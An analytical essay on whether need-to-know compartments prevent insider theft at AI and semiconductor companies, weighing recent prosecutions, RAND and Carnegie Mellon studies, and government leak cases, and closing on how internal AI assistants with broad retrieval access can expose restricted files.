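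*The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it used its own AI models to study the device and identify who had planted it. A second recorder allegedly turned up in an unattended bag on 5 October. The FBI arrested the engineer on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day.

Prosecutors say they found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer. Dozens recorded conversations at OpenAI throughout September, and many of these included "discussions of what may be trade secrets", according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The recorder was reportedly installed around 28 September, so if both dates are correct, someone must have used another device or hidden this one earlier. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI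 HQ* (2026) reports that he had AI-generated transcripts sorted by date and content, and that foreign government representatives took part in at least one recorded conversation.

Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. His trial will start on 20 January 2027 before Vince Chhabria, the judge in Ding's case, according to Constantin's *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January* (2026). Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage or trade secret theft, so they don't have to prove that OpenAI took reasonable measures or that anyone discussed a trade secret in the room.

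In November the defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse approved Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond on 24 November, saying "there is no spy story that we're talking about right now", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The next day prosecutors asked the court to send him back to jail, citing his contacts with Saudi officials. They were due to argue for this at a hearing on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

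OpenAI already had a need-to-know rule for the conference room, and Alfozan was not allowed in. If the allegations are true, the rule failed because nothing physically enforced it. A door that opened only for authorised staff, or regular searches of the room, would have helped more than stricter file permissions.

### Does restricting files push spies towards conversations?

Since 2024, OpenAI had been letting only the staff working on a project see it, a practice it calls tenting. A spy who can't open a project's files might try to overhear the people who can. If that happens often, restricting files would prevent less theft than a company expects.

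The case gives only weak support to this idea. Prosecutors say Alfozan also uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). If so, he was collecting documents as well as conversations. OpenAI says no model weights, source code or customer data were taken, but that doesn't rule out the theft of other confidential files.

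He may have taken the files he could reach and recorded meetings to learn the rest. But executives' conversations would be worth recording even at a company that didn't restrict employees' access to information. Meetings in this room often covered research, product plans and dealings with governments, and people say things in such meetings that they never write down.

It would help to know whether Alfozan had asked for files and been refused. A comparison of how often employees bugged meetings before and after their companies restricted files would help more, though it would miss any recordings that nobody found. Alfozan's case can't provide that comparison, because he joined OpenAI about a year after it began tightening access and never worked there under the older rules.

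Restricting files could be worthwhile even if some spies turn to recording conversations instead. Someone who opens a file looks like any other user, whereas someone who plants a recorder has to enter a room where cameras or colleagues may catch them. A thief also can't get a model's weights or a complete codebase from a recorded meeting, though they can easily get an algorithmic insight.

### TSMC's former engineer and his old coworkers

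After Chen Li-ming left TSMC for Tokyo Electron, he needed other people's access to get TSMC's documents. At TSMC he had worked on yield, the share of chips on a wafer that function. From mid-2023 he met former coworkers in restaurants and private homes and persuaded them to show him internal documents, according to 凤凰网's *台积电泄密案新进展* (2026), a Chinese news report. He obtained more than ten documents containing trade secrets. He also allegedly asked another engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, for information about several generations of manufacturing technology and about important gases, chemicals and equipment.

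The case became public in August 2025, about two years after Chen's first requests, when TSMC said that routine monitoring had revealed unauthorised activity.

Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court convicted the two Chens under the National Security Act and other laws, according to CNA's *台積電洩密案 前工程師陳力銘判10年、陳韋傑6年定讞* (2026). Chen Li-ming received ten years in prison and Chen Wei-chieh six. Two other engineers received sentences of three and two years and did not appeal. The Supreme Court rejected the Chens' appeals on 30 July 2026, which made their sentences final, as Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026) reports. A Tokyo Electron employee admitted destroying evidence and received a suspended sentence of ten months, according to 謝's *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞* (2026).

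Tokyo Electron had a legitimate reason to learn something about TSMC's process, because an equipment supplier has to know what its machines must do. TSMC could decide how much to tell it through official channels, but Chen bypassed that decision by going to his former coworkers.

Public accounts don't show whether each coworker needed the documents for a current task. If some didn't, stricter need-to-know access would have reduced what Chen could get from them, but it would have done little to protect documents they used every day. TSMC could have made the meetings much less useful by letting staff open its process secrets only inside its own buildings, although staff could still have described what they remembered.

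Taiwanese prosecutors brought a separate case against a former TSMC deputy manager on 20 July 2026. *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (James, 2026) reports that prosecutors accuse the manager of copying 21 confidential documents and link the case to a Chinese company that analyses semiconductor materials. The case grew out of an investigation into an alleged spy network with links to the Chinese military. If that investigation exposed the copying, counterintelligence investigators found a theft that TSMC's own controls had not detected.

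### Samsung's memory process

In December 2025, South Korean prosecutors announced charges against ten people, including former Samsung employees, over memory technology that allegedly went to the Chinese manufacturer CXMT. This case involves the researcher accused of writing out more than 600 process steps by hand. In a related case in February 2025, a Seoul trial court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing memory technology to CXMT.

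Samsung could have limited the loss by giving each team access only to its own part of the process, so that people who worked on etching, for example, couldn't read the settings for depositing new layers. But some engineers have to see the whole sequence, because a change in one step can ruin a later one. If the researcher had such a job, he would still have had access to most of what he allegedly copied, even under need-to-know rules.

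A buyer can also recruit from several teams. Suppose a process is divided equally among six teams of 30 people, and each person has an independent one-in-ten chance of agreeing to sell their part. If the buyer approaches one person in each team, the chance that all six agree is one in a million. If the buyer is willing to ask everybody, the chance of finding at least one seller in every team is

(1 − 0.9^30)^6 ≈ 77%

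The numbers are invented, and one in ten is probably far too high for most companies. The example shows that dividing a secret won't necessarily keep it from a persistent buyer. But the buyer would have to approach nearly 60 people on average, even if they stopped in each team as soon as someone agreed. Anyone who refused could warn the company. Compartments can therefore make recruitment easier to detect, provided employees know how to report an approach and trust the company to act on it.

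### xAI's early engineer

Xuechen Li joined xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers. xAI sued him in August 2025, alleging that he had copied trade secrets onto his own devices before leaving for OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*, xAI had let him sell millions of dollars' worth of company shares, partly because it wanted to keep him. The alleged copying took place on the day of the second sale. He resigned three days later, and xAI said it discovered the copying about two weeks later in a routine review of security logs.

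Li helped to develop and train Grok, so he needed much of this information for his work. A team of 20 can't easily limit each member's access to one part of a model when most of them work on several. As the company grew, it could have restricted newer projects to the people working on them, but Li would have kept access to his own. Software that blocked transfers to personal devices would have been more useful here than a shorter access list.

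xAI alleged in its complaint that the information could save a competitor billions of dollars and years of research. xAI had an obvious reason to give a high estimate, and a competitor with its own models might have gained much less.

In September 2025, xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had recruited xAI's staff to obtain secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 because xAI hadn't adequately alleged misconduct by OpenAI itself, but she allowed xAI to file a revised one. Her ruling didn't decide whether Li had taken anything, but it shows that a company can have detailed evidence against a former engineer and still lack a case against the engineer's new employer, which may not have asked for or used the files.

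### Access and copies that outlast the job

An access list is useful only if the company removes people from it in time. Chang Liu, an engineer, moved to OpenAI in January 2026 after eight years at Apple. According to JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026), Apple alleges in its suit against OpenAI that Liu kept a company laptop and discovered that a login flaw still let him into Apple's network storage. He allegedly told a former colleague that he found this funny, then downloaded material. No court has tested these claims. If they are true, narrower access would have limited what Liu could reach, but closing his account properly would have kept him out.

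Cutting off an employee's access doesn't recover copies they have already made. In February 2026, prosecutors unsealed charges against Samaneh Ghandali, her sister Soroor and Samaneh's husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi, of stealing trade secrets about processors for mobile devices. Both sisters had worked at Google. The company noticed unusual activity in August 2023 and cut off Samaneh's access, according to VPNCentral's *Silicon Valley Engineers Indicted for Stealing Google Trade Secrets*. The US Department of Justice alleges that she and her husband kept using Google secrets stored on their personal devices.

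Google's monitoring therefore detected Ghandali, although it had missed the uploads that Ding finished three months earlier. They may have copied the files differently, or the software may have been set up differently, so neither case is a fair test of the whole system.

Prosecutors also allege that Samaneh photographed confidential information from her husband Khosravi's employer on the screen of his work computer. She didn't need the company's permission because he had it. Need-to-know software can check whose account opens a document, but it usually can't check who else is in the room.

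### Why prosecuted cases are a biased sample

A theft appears in court records only if someone detects it, investigators identify a suspect and the company is willing to go public. Prosecutors also need a defendant they can bring to court. According to prosecutors, Alfozan had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, three days after his arrest. If OpenAI's staff had found the recorder two weeks later, he might already have been beyond prosecutors' reach.

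These conditions make some kinds of theft more likely to reach court than others. Suppose insiders leak secrets equally often by copying files and by talking, and companies detect one in five of the copied files but only one in a hundred of the conversations. Even if every detected leak led to a prosecution, courts would see 20 cases of copying for every case involving a conversation. These numbers are also invented, but a real difference of this kind would make copying look like a much larger share of leaks than it is.

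Better monitoring can make a company look worse because it detects more thefts. A company with poor logs may detect none. Some companies avoid court because a trial could expose their security failings or more of their secrets. Civil suits may overstate losses, because a company suing a competitor may want publicity and has an incentive to make its loss sound as large as possible.

The sample also leaves out thefts that access controls prevented, because there is usually nothing to prosecute when an engineer can't open a chip specification and gives up. Court cases can show how people get around controls, but not how many people the controls stopped.

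### The cases compared

A tighter compartment looks most useful when people can open material outside their own jobs, as Ding probably could. It helps much less against someone like Li, who worked on the secrets every day. In the OpenAI and Apple cases, the company mainly needed to enforce a limit it had already set. The table's judgements about compartments are estimates that assume the allegations are true.

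| Case | What the person took or sought | Needed for work? | What exposed it | Likely effect of a tighter compartment | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Ding) | Documents about AI chips and data centres | GPU material, yes; most TPU designs, probably not | A public talk in Beijing, then a search of the logs | Smaller loss | Theft convictions stand; both sides are appealing |
| OpenAI (Alfozan) | Executives' conversations and, allegedly, confidential files | Conversations, no; files, unclear | Staff found the recorder | Prevention of the recording, if physically enforced | Not-guilty plea; trial on 20 January 2027 |
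| TSMC (Chen Li-ming) | Documents about manufacturing processes | Chen, no; his former coworkers, unclear | TSMC's monitoring | Smaller loss | Convictions final since 30 July 2026 |
| Samsung and CXMT | More than 600 steps of a memory process | Unclear, but plausible for a process researcher | Unclear; no file transfer to detect | Smaller loss, unless the job required the whole process | Charges against ten people announced in December 2025 |
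| xAI (Li) | Material about Grok | Much of it, yes | A review of security logs | Little | Civil allegations; suit against OpenAI dismissed in February 2026, with permission to revise it |
| Google (Ghandali) | Secrets about mobile processors | Unclear | Google's monitoring | Smaller loss, but no effect on existing copies | Charges unsealed in February 2026 |
| Apple (Liu) | Material in network storage | No, after leaving | Unclear | Smaller loss; closing the account would have prevented it | Civil allegations, untested in court |

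## What studies and government experience show about compartmentalisation

Expert panels, studies of convicted thieves and the history of government leaks all provide some evidence on compartmentalisation, but none of them compares people working under tight access rules with similar people working without them. That comparison is needed to find out how many thefts a shorter access list would prevent.

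### What a good test would look like

In an ideal study, a company with many similar project teams would move some of them, chosen at random, to need-to-know access and leave the rest as they were. If managers chose the teams, they would put the most valuable projects in compartments first. Those projects attract more thieves, so a simple comparison could make compartments appear to cause theft.

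The researchers would also need to count leaks in a way that doesn't depend on the company detecting them, since new compartments usually come with better logs. If actual leaks fell from ten to six while the share the company detected rose from 20% to 50%, recorded leaks would rise from two to three.

Phishing researchers avoid this problem because they send the fake emails themselves and can count every click. Researchers could study access in a similar way by having testers with ordinary employee accounts try to reach a bait document in each team's files. They would know about every success. This would measure how easily someone with an ordinary account can reach a secret, though not how often real employees decide to steal one.

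Real leaks are so rare that a trial would have to be enormous. Suppose 2% of teams leak a secret each year under open access and compartments halve that to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a one-year trial would need this many teams in each group:

7.85 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

The 7.85 comes from the two chosen error rates. No AI company has 4,600 comparable research teams. Several companies could pool their results, but they would have to tell one another how often they had lost secrets.

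None of the studies below meets this standard. Companies or intelligence agencies may have made better comparisons privately, but they have little reason to publish them.

### RAND's panel of experts

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based their five security levels largely on the opinions of 20 specialists. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed in their own time. The researchers also held 45-minute interviews with eight experts. The participants' listed expertise included security engineering (four people), security leadership (four), human intelligence (three) and hardware security (three). Only one person was listed under AI research and one under AI safety, so the panel included few people who did the kind of work that compartmentalisation would restrict.

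Before the workshop, participants received definitions and worksheets. They judged which attacks were feasible for each of the five classes of adversary, and how well the proposed defences would work. The results for attacks appear on a scale from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility), but according to the methods chapter, participants gave yes-or-no answers, which the researchers combined and converted to five points. A 5 therefore probably means that nearly all participants thought an attack was possible, not that they thought it was easy. The chapter on attacks refers readers to Appendix D for the full scores, but that appendix describes compartments instead, so readers can't check how divided participants were about a particular attack.

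The researchers then compared the ratings for attackers with the ratings for defences to calculate "gap scores", and used these to adjust levels that looked too weak or too strong. Both sets of ratings were opinions, so a small gap shows only that the experts considered a level adequate. Nobody tested the levels against an attacker, and participants' later comments on the draft framework could correct mistakes but couldn't replace such a test.

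The experts strongly agreed that protecting algorithmic insights requires sophisticated compartments. They also agreed that insiders and human intelligence operations are primary risks, and they agreed on most of what the first two levels should contain. They disagreed about physical security. Some with cybersecurity backgrounds doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were necessary or worth the money, while most from the intelligence community considered them essential.

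That split suggests that the ratings partly reflect where people had worked. The agreement on compartments could too, since intelligence agencies have used them for decades and teach them as standard practice. If all twenty people had the same training, they could share the same mistake. Their agreement still has some value, because specialists in human intelligence may know of cases that never became public, though readers can't examine them.

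RAND also makes a fairly modest claim for compartments. They are meant to limit the "blast radius" of a breach and reduce the number of people who know all of an organisation's most sensitive techniques. In their online summary, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise say that compartments reduce the consequences of a compromise. A company could reduce those consequences without having fewer breaches.

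### What 48 prosecuted thieves took

Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme has collected cases of insider crime since 2002. *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011) used court records and press reports to analyse 48 thefts that led to prosecutions in US courts.

| Finding | Share of the 48 cases |
|---|---|
| Had authorised access to the material when they stole it | Almost three-quarters |
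| Stole within their own area of responsibility | 79% |
| Had helped to develop what they stole | 48% |
| Stole something within a month of leaving | 56% |
| Worked with at least one other insider | About 19% |
| Used administrator privileges | None |

According to a book chapter on the same research, excerpted by InformIT, these insiders usually stole information they already used in their jobs, and did so at the office during normal hours.

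A strict need-to-know rule could have stopped the 21% who stole outside their own area. It might also have blocked some of the other 79%, because an area of responsibility is broader than a current task, as it was for Ding.

Like other samples of court cases, this one leaves out anyone whom access controls stopped, which can distort the percentage. Suppose 100 employees want to steal something, 40 from their own projects and 60 from other people's. With no internal limits, all 100 succeed, and 40% of the thieves have stolen from their own projects. With perfect limits, only the 40 succeed, and the figure is 100%. A high percentage can therefore mean that the controls work well, or that few people want their colleagues' secrets. Moore and colleagues don't report how many other employees could open the stolen material, which might have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

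They divided the cases into two groups. Twenty-seven involved "Entitled Independents", who acted mostly alone and often took work they regarded as their own. The other 21 involved an "Ambitious Leader", who recruited insiders or was one, and usually wanted the material for a competing business. In 52% of these 21 cases, the lead insider was authorised to see only part of the target and had to find a way to get the rest. One of these insiders asked her supervisor to put her on a special project with access to highly sensitive information, and a few weeks later she left the country with a company laptop and many documents.

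These cases are the study's best evidence in favour of compartments. Moore and colleagues argue that the more a company divides access, the more planning and accomplices a thief needs, and a colleague might notice each request for access or attempt to recruit help. All 21 Ambitious Leader cases had warning signs of some kind. However, the researchers found those signs by looking back at known thefts, and many honest employees also ask to join special projects.

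Compartments might also reduce total losses proportionally more than they reduce the number of thefts. Twelve of the 48 thefts were meant to benefit a foreign company or government, and their average financial impact was more than four times that of the domestic cases. All twelve fitted the Ambitious Leader pattern, in which thieves more often had to go beyond their own access. Twelve cases are too few to be confident about this, and Moore and colleagues warn that their findings can't be reliably generalised beyond the sample.

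Logs rarely exposed these thefts. Non-technical employees discovered 72% of the thefts for which the researchers could identify the discoverer. Some companies found out when a new competitor appeared. One thief was demonstrating a slightly altered version of his former employer's software at a trade show when his old coworkers saw it.

### The last weeks of a job

If most thieves act shortly before they leave, a company could closely review departing employees' activity instead of trying to examine everyone's. *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders* (Moore, McIntire and colleagues, 2013) estimated how much theft such a review would cover. Only 26 of the 93 initial cases had the right sequence of events and exact enough dates.

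They measured the number of days between each thief's last known theft and their departure, then looked for a mathematical curve that fitted the results. The best was a geometric distribution with a daily probability of 0.02049. Under this curve, the chance that the last theft falls within d days of departure is roughly

1 − (1 − 0.02049)^d

That gives about 35% for three weeks, 46% for 30 days and 71% for 60 days. The researchers concluded that reviewing the last two months could cover about 70% of final thefts.

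The curve fitted the data badly, as a statistical test confirmed. A comparison with the earlier study also suggests some error. Anyone who stole within 30 days of leaving must have made their last theft in that period, so the two studies should give similar 30-day figures, but the curve predicts 46% and the earlier sample had 56%. The researchers said their method deliberately erred towards a longer review period, which fits this difference, but the samples also differed.

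The choice of cases also favoured the result, because the 26 included only people who stole before leaving and whose employers discovered the theft after they had gone. This excluded any employee who passed secrets to a competitor for years while staying in the job.

The 70% is only the share of final thefts that happened during the review period. Someone would still have to recognise them among legitimate downloads, and the researchers knew of no organisation that had tried the method. The review can also come too late to prevent most of the loss. A two-month review would have covered Ding's December 2023 upload, but he had copied more than 1,000 other files by May 2023. The review would be useful mainly as a reason to search older logs.

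### Recent surveys and studies of employees

Much recent research tests how well software can detect suspicious behaviour rather than whether narrower access prevents leaks. Surveys paid for by security vendors give figures for the benefits of access controls, but they are weak evidence.

*Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks* (Ponemon, 2026) describes a survey of 354 organisations. DTEX, which sells insider-risk software, sponsored the survey. The paper attributes average savings of $6.1 million to privileged access management, meaning tools that restrict and record the use of powerful accounts, and $5.1 million to software that analyses users' behaviour.

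These figures measure money saved, not leaks prevented. Organisations that buy such tools may also have bigger security teams or better-trained staff, which may explain some of the savings. The survey counts careless mistakes and stolen passwords as well as deliberate theft, and careless mistakes were the most common. Its totals are also hard to reconcile. The averages for negligence, malice and credential theft add up to 25.4 incidents per organisation, but 7,490 incidents across 354 organisations is about 21 each. A different way of calculating the averages might explain the gap.

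In the survey, 68% of organisations had at least 21 insider incidents a year, up from 57% in the 2024 research. This could mean that more incidents happened or that organisations got better at finding them.

A better study would also have to check whether employees follow the access rules. Beedie School of Business' *The hazards of Confidential Information rules in the workplace* (2015) describes research at two high-tech organisations, where employees bent or broke confidentiality rules that got in the way of their work. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Keeping Trade Secrets Secret* reports that many employees knew about their company's access restrictions but didn't really understand them. If researchers sorted companies by their written policies, they could classify a company as strict even though everyone there ignores the rules.

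Rules may also affect how obliged employees feel to protect secrets. *Should I Keep a Secret?* used survey interviews with 111 employees of two high-tech organisations and found that their sense of obligation depended partly on how familiar they were with the procedures. The study did not measure whether they actually kept secrets.

### Los Alamos and the atomic spies

Governments have used compartments for much longer than AI companies, and some of their failures are unusually well documented. General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, on a need-to-know basis. Most of its more than 100,000 workers didn't know they were helping to make a bomb. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the weapon, obtained looser rules there so that scientists could discuss problems across groups.

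Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, and Theodore Hall, who arrived at Los Alamos at 18, separately gave the Soviet Union information about the plutonium bomb. Groves's compartments didn't stop them because both worked on the bomb's design and so were inside the relevant one. Stricter rules at Los Alamos might have reduced what they learned from other groups, but both would still have known about their own work.

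Fuchs also knew about more than one part of the project. He had worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, a method of enriching uranium, before he moved to Los Alamos in 1944. Brewer and Nash's rule could have blocked the move by treating the work at the two sites as conflicting, but Los Alamos would then have had to do without a physicist its staff wanted.

A third spy, the machinist David Greenglass, worked at the same laboratory as Fuchs and spied for the same country, but he saw much less of the design and passed on cruder information. This is what one would expect if narrower access limits the damage. The comparison is rough, because Greenglass also had no training as a physicist and might have passed on less than Fuchs even with the same access.

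Access lists didn't expose Fuchs or Hall while they were spying. Years later, American codebreakers identified both men from intercepted Soviet messages. Fuchs confessed in 1950, and the United States never prosecuted Hall.

### Manning and Snowden

Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks about 250,000 diplomatic cables and several hundred thousand military reports in 2010. After the September 2001 attacks, the US government had encouraged agencies to share more information so that analysts could connect scattered warnings. The State Department's cables were on a classified network that the military used, and Manning could open cables that had nothing to do with Iraq. She copied files onto discs. Investigators learned about her from a hacker she had confided in online.

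Limiting analysts to their own region would have greatly reduced what she could take, though she would probably still have had many of the Iraq reports. The State Department later cut the network's connection to its cable database. That change protected the cables from the network's other users, but nobody can tell how many of those users would have leaked anything.

Edward Snowden took a large number of files from the NSA while working for contractors in 2012 and 2013. For much of that time he was a system administrator, so he had unusually wide access and a good reason to move files. Administrators need to keep systems running but don't usually need to read what is stored on them, so the access rules allowed him more than his job required.

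In 2013 the NSA said it would introduce a two-person rule for some administrator work and cut the number of system administrators by about 90%. These measures addressed Snowden's use of administrator privileges, which appears to be unusual in commercial theft, since none of the 48 thieves in the Carnegie Mellon sample used such privileges.

The reforms didn't end leaks at the NSA. In May 2017 Reality Winner, another contractor, printed a classified report about Russian hacking and mailed it to a news site. The agency's records showed that six people had printed the report and that only Winner had emailed with the site from a work computer. The FBI arrested her less than a month after she printed it. Investigators could act quickly because the agency had logged print jobs and few people had printed the report.

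### Jack Teixeira's unit

Jack Teixeira, a junior member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, maintained computers for an intelligence unit. According to the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023), this work required access to top-secret systems but not to the intelligence on them. He began posting secret intelligence on the chat platform Discord as early as February 2022. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and he later pleaded guilty.

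The network did not enforce that distinction. Many people in the unit believed that a top-secret clearance and a login entitled them to read anything they could find. Managers added to the confusion by encouraging computer staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings to learn why their work mattered. Defense One (2023) quotes the Air Force's later statement that clearance and need-to-know are "two fundamentally distinct concepts".

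Colleagues noticed Teixeira's interest in intelligence four times.

| Date | What they saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| July or August 2022 | He was viewing intelligence on top-secret websites | Told his supervisor, who made no written record |
| 15 September 2022 | He was viewing intelligence and writing on a sticky note | Told him to shred the note and stop, but never checked the note or whether he shredded it |
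| 25 October 2022 | He asked very detailed questions at a briefing and tried to answer some himself | Ordered him again to stop |
| 30 January 2023 | He was viewing intelligence again | Gave security officials a heavily reduced account |

After each incident he could still open the same material, so the orders to stop depended entirely on his obedience. The inspector general found that three people who knew they had to report such behaviour deliberately did not. Some members of the unit feared that security officials might "overreact". A proper report would probably have led officials to restrict his access and ended the leak several months earlier.

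The controls on paper documents were no better. Sometimes only a three-person crew was in the building at night, and its members could work alone for hours. Nobody monitored what they printed. Teixeira first typed up extracts from the documents and later took documents home to photograph them.

The inspector general also identified a weakness in the rule itself. Under a 1995 executive order, the person who holds information decides whether someone else needs to know it. This makes sense when an officer hands over a folder, but when an employee searches a database, nobody makes that decision unless software does. The same weakness existed in 2010, when Manning could search the cables without asking the people who wrote them.

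This investigation is good evidence of what happened in one unit, but it began after the leak. Inspectors held group sessions with 199 people, and 80% of them thought the security training was ineffective. Without similar sessions in units that had no leak, it is hard to know whether this unit was unusually careless. The Air Force disciplined 15 people and changed its procedures for classified access.

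The government cases involve different kinds of failure, and tighter rules on paper would have helped with only some of them.

| Case | Did the job require the material? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fuchs and Hall | Mostly yes | The rule admitted people who proved disloyal |
| Manning | Much of it, no | Need-to-know was the rule, but the network didn't enforce it |
| Snowden | Access to systems, yes; most of their contents, no | The rule gave administrators too much access |
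| Teixeira | Access to systems, yes; their contents, no | Need-to-know was the rule, but neither software nor supervisors enforced it |

### Smaller losses, fewer leaks or faster attribution

The table below holds each kind of evidence to the standard for a good test.

| Evidence | Compares tight and wide access? | Counts leaks that nobody detected? | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's panel | No | No | What 20 specialists expect to work |
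| Carnegie Mellon's 48 cases | No | No | How prosecuted thieves behaved |
| Carnegie Mellon's 26 cases | No | No | When some departing thieves acted |
| Ponemon's survey | Not between matched groups | No | What organisations with certain tools report saving |
| Government cases | Only informally | No | What wide or narrow access allowed in particular leaks |

The best-supported claim is that compartments reduce the loss from each breach. An account can't copy files that it can't open, and a company can check which files each account can open without waiting for a theft. Suppose a company has ten equally valuable sets of secrets and an intruder takes over a random employee's account. The intruder can take all ten sets if every account can open everything, but only one if each account can open only one. Even if compartments doubled the number of breaches, the expected loss would fall by 80%.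 The benefit would be smaller against a thief who deliberately targets the most valuable compartment, and the calculation doesn't cover secrets that people repeat in conversation.

The evidence that compartments reduce the number of leaks is much weaker. Tighter access would probably prevent some leaks. Teixeira, for example, might have had nothing to post if his login had covered only maintenance. But Fuchs and Hall would still have had secrets to pass on. Nobody knows how common each kind of insider is, and the Carnegie Mellon figures can't settle it because they exclude the people whom access controls stopped.

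Quickly identifying who is responsible for a leak or theft depends more on logs than on short access lists. Google traced Ding's uploads through its network records, and the NSA found Winner by checking who had printed the leaked report. A short list helps more when a leak leaves no record, such as one made in conversation. Investigators would then start with perhaps 200 possible sources instead of 160,000, although they would first have to learn that the secret was out.

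## What need-to-know rules cannot stop, and what they cost

A need-to-know rule determines who can open a document, but not what those people do with it. It also has to make exceptions for administrators, executives, suppliers and software whose work spans compartments. And it shuts out honest colleagues who might have reused the work, corrected it or noticed that it was dangerous.

### People inside the compartment

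An engineer who needs a chip specification for work can also steal it. In the earlier model, limiting access to 200 daily users still left an 18% chance of a leak each year. Controls on copying can reduce this risk without stopping anyone from reading. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose that, at ISL4, guards check people leaving secure rooms for drives, printouts and photographs. These checks cannot stop an engineer from describing the design to a rival from memory.

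Colleagues outside the compartment may see its secrets too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which security testers tried to read sensitive information from screens and desks at 46 companies in eight countries. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. 3M paid for the research and sells privacy filters for screens, so it had an interest in a high figure. Filters, clear desks and separate rooms help only if staff use them consistently. Conversations need protection too, as the recorder found at OpenAI shows.

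### Administrators and executives

System administrators maintain many compartments, which is how Edward Snowden came to have such wide access at the NSA. A company can encrypt the files its administrators manage and give the keys to a different team. The administrators can then back up, move or delete the files without being able to read them.

The team with the keys then becomes the weak point. Requiring two people to use a key helps, unless they collude. If the key system fails, engineers may be unable to work until someone bypasses it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow no exceptions to the strictest controls at ISL5, even when systems are down. Most commercial companies would probably accept the security risk to avoid an outage.

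Executives compare projects, divide computing power among them and approve releases, and they can often do this using summaries. Someone choosing between two training methods needs to know what each costs and achieves, not every setting. But a competitor would also want those summaries, and an executive who wants the full details can pressure the employee who is supposed to refuse.

At ISL4, staff with the most sensitive access must tell the company's insider-risk team about relationships that could create a conflict of interest or expose them to coercion. This is awkward when the person disclosing is in charge of the team. According to Nolan's *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after reports of a relationship with a woman whom US intelligence suspected of being a Chinese asset. The board reinstated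 him within two weeks, saying that input from senior government officials had left it confident he posed no national security risk. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Huang told Congress he had not known she might be an asset and had not disclosed the relationship to the government. A company could have executives disclose to independent directors instead, but it would still depend on the executives to do so.

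### What employees remember when they leave

Closing an account doesn't remove what its owner knows. Compartments limit how much each person learns, and an exit interview can remind a departing engineer which techniques are still secret. The knowledge people take with them is still hard to police, partly because some of the most useful knowledge is about failure. Participants in RAND's study pointed to the value of knowing what doesn't work. An engineer who steers a new employer away from a dead end can save it months of experiments without copying anything, and the former employer may never find out.

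California, where several leading AI companies are based, voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. A company can instead pay departing staff for a notice period during which they no longer see new work. How much this helps depends on what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call an insight's shelf life, which can range from weeks to years. If a technique lost half its value to competitors every six months, a six-month notice period would halve what a new employer could gain from it. If the technique took five years to lose half its value, the same notice period would reduce the gain by only about 7%.

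### Copies held by suppliers

AI developers keep secrets on computers that belong to other companies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list cloud providers, chat and document services, security tools that can read the codebase, and contractors. The attackers who breached the US Office of Personnel Management, the agency that holds federal employees' records, used credentials stolen from a subcontractor.

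Encryption works well for suppliers that only store files, because the customer can keep the keys. It works less well when the supplier has to use the contents. A foundry, for example, must be able to read a chip's layout to make the chip, so its employees may be able to steal the layout. The customer can send only what the job requires, insist on the right to inspect the supplier's controls, and check that old copies are deleted, but it can't manage the supplier's access lists.

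Using different suppliers for different compartments, as at ISL5, limits the damage from each breach but increases the number of companies that could be breached. Some suppliers may also be fronts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an intelligence service could set up a company and offer consulting, investment or a takeover in order to ask technical questions. Checking who owns a new partner before sharing anything would catch the cruder attempts.

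### AI assistants with wide access

Many internal AI assistants search a company's files for passages related to a question and give them to the model. If the search uses the assistant's own permissions, an engineer on the Kestrel chip who asks about scheduling memory requests could receive an answer based on Heron's restricted code. Running each search with the permissions of the person asking prevents this, because the model then receives only passages that person could have opened.

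That doesn't help with anything the model learned in training. A model's weights have no access list for individual facts, so a model trained on both chips' documents might reveal Heron's details to anyone who can use it. Software that checks answers may catch an exact copy but miss a paraphrase. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose that, at ISL2, someone review any use of sensitive insights as training data. A company could also train a separate model for each compartment, but this would cost more and make each assistant less useful.

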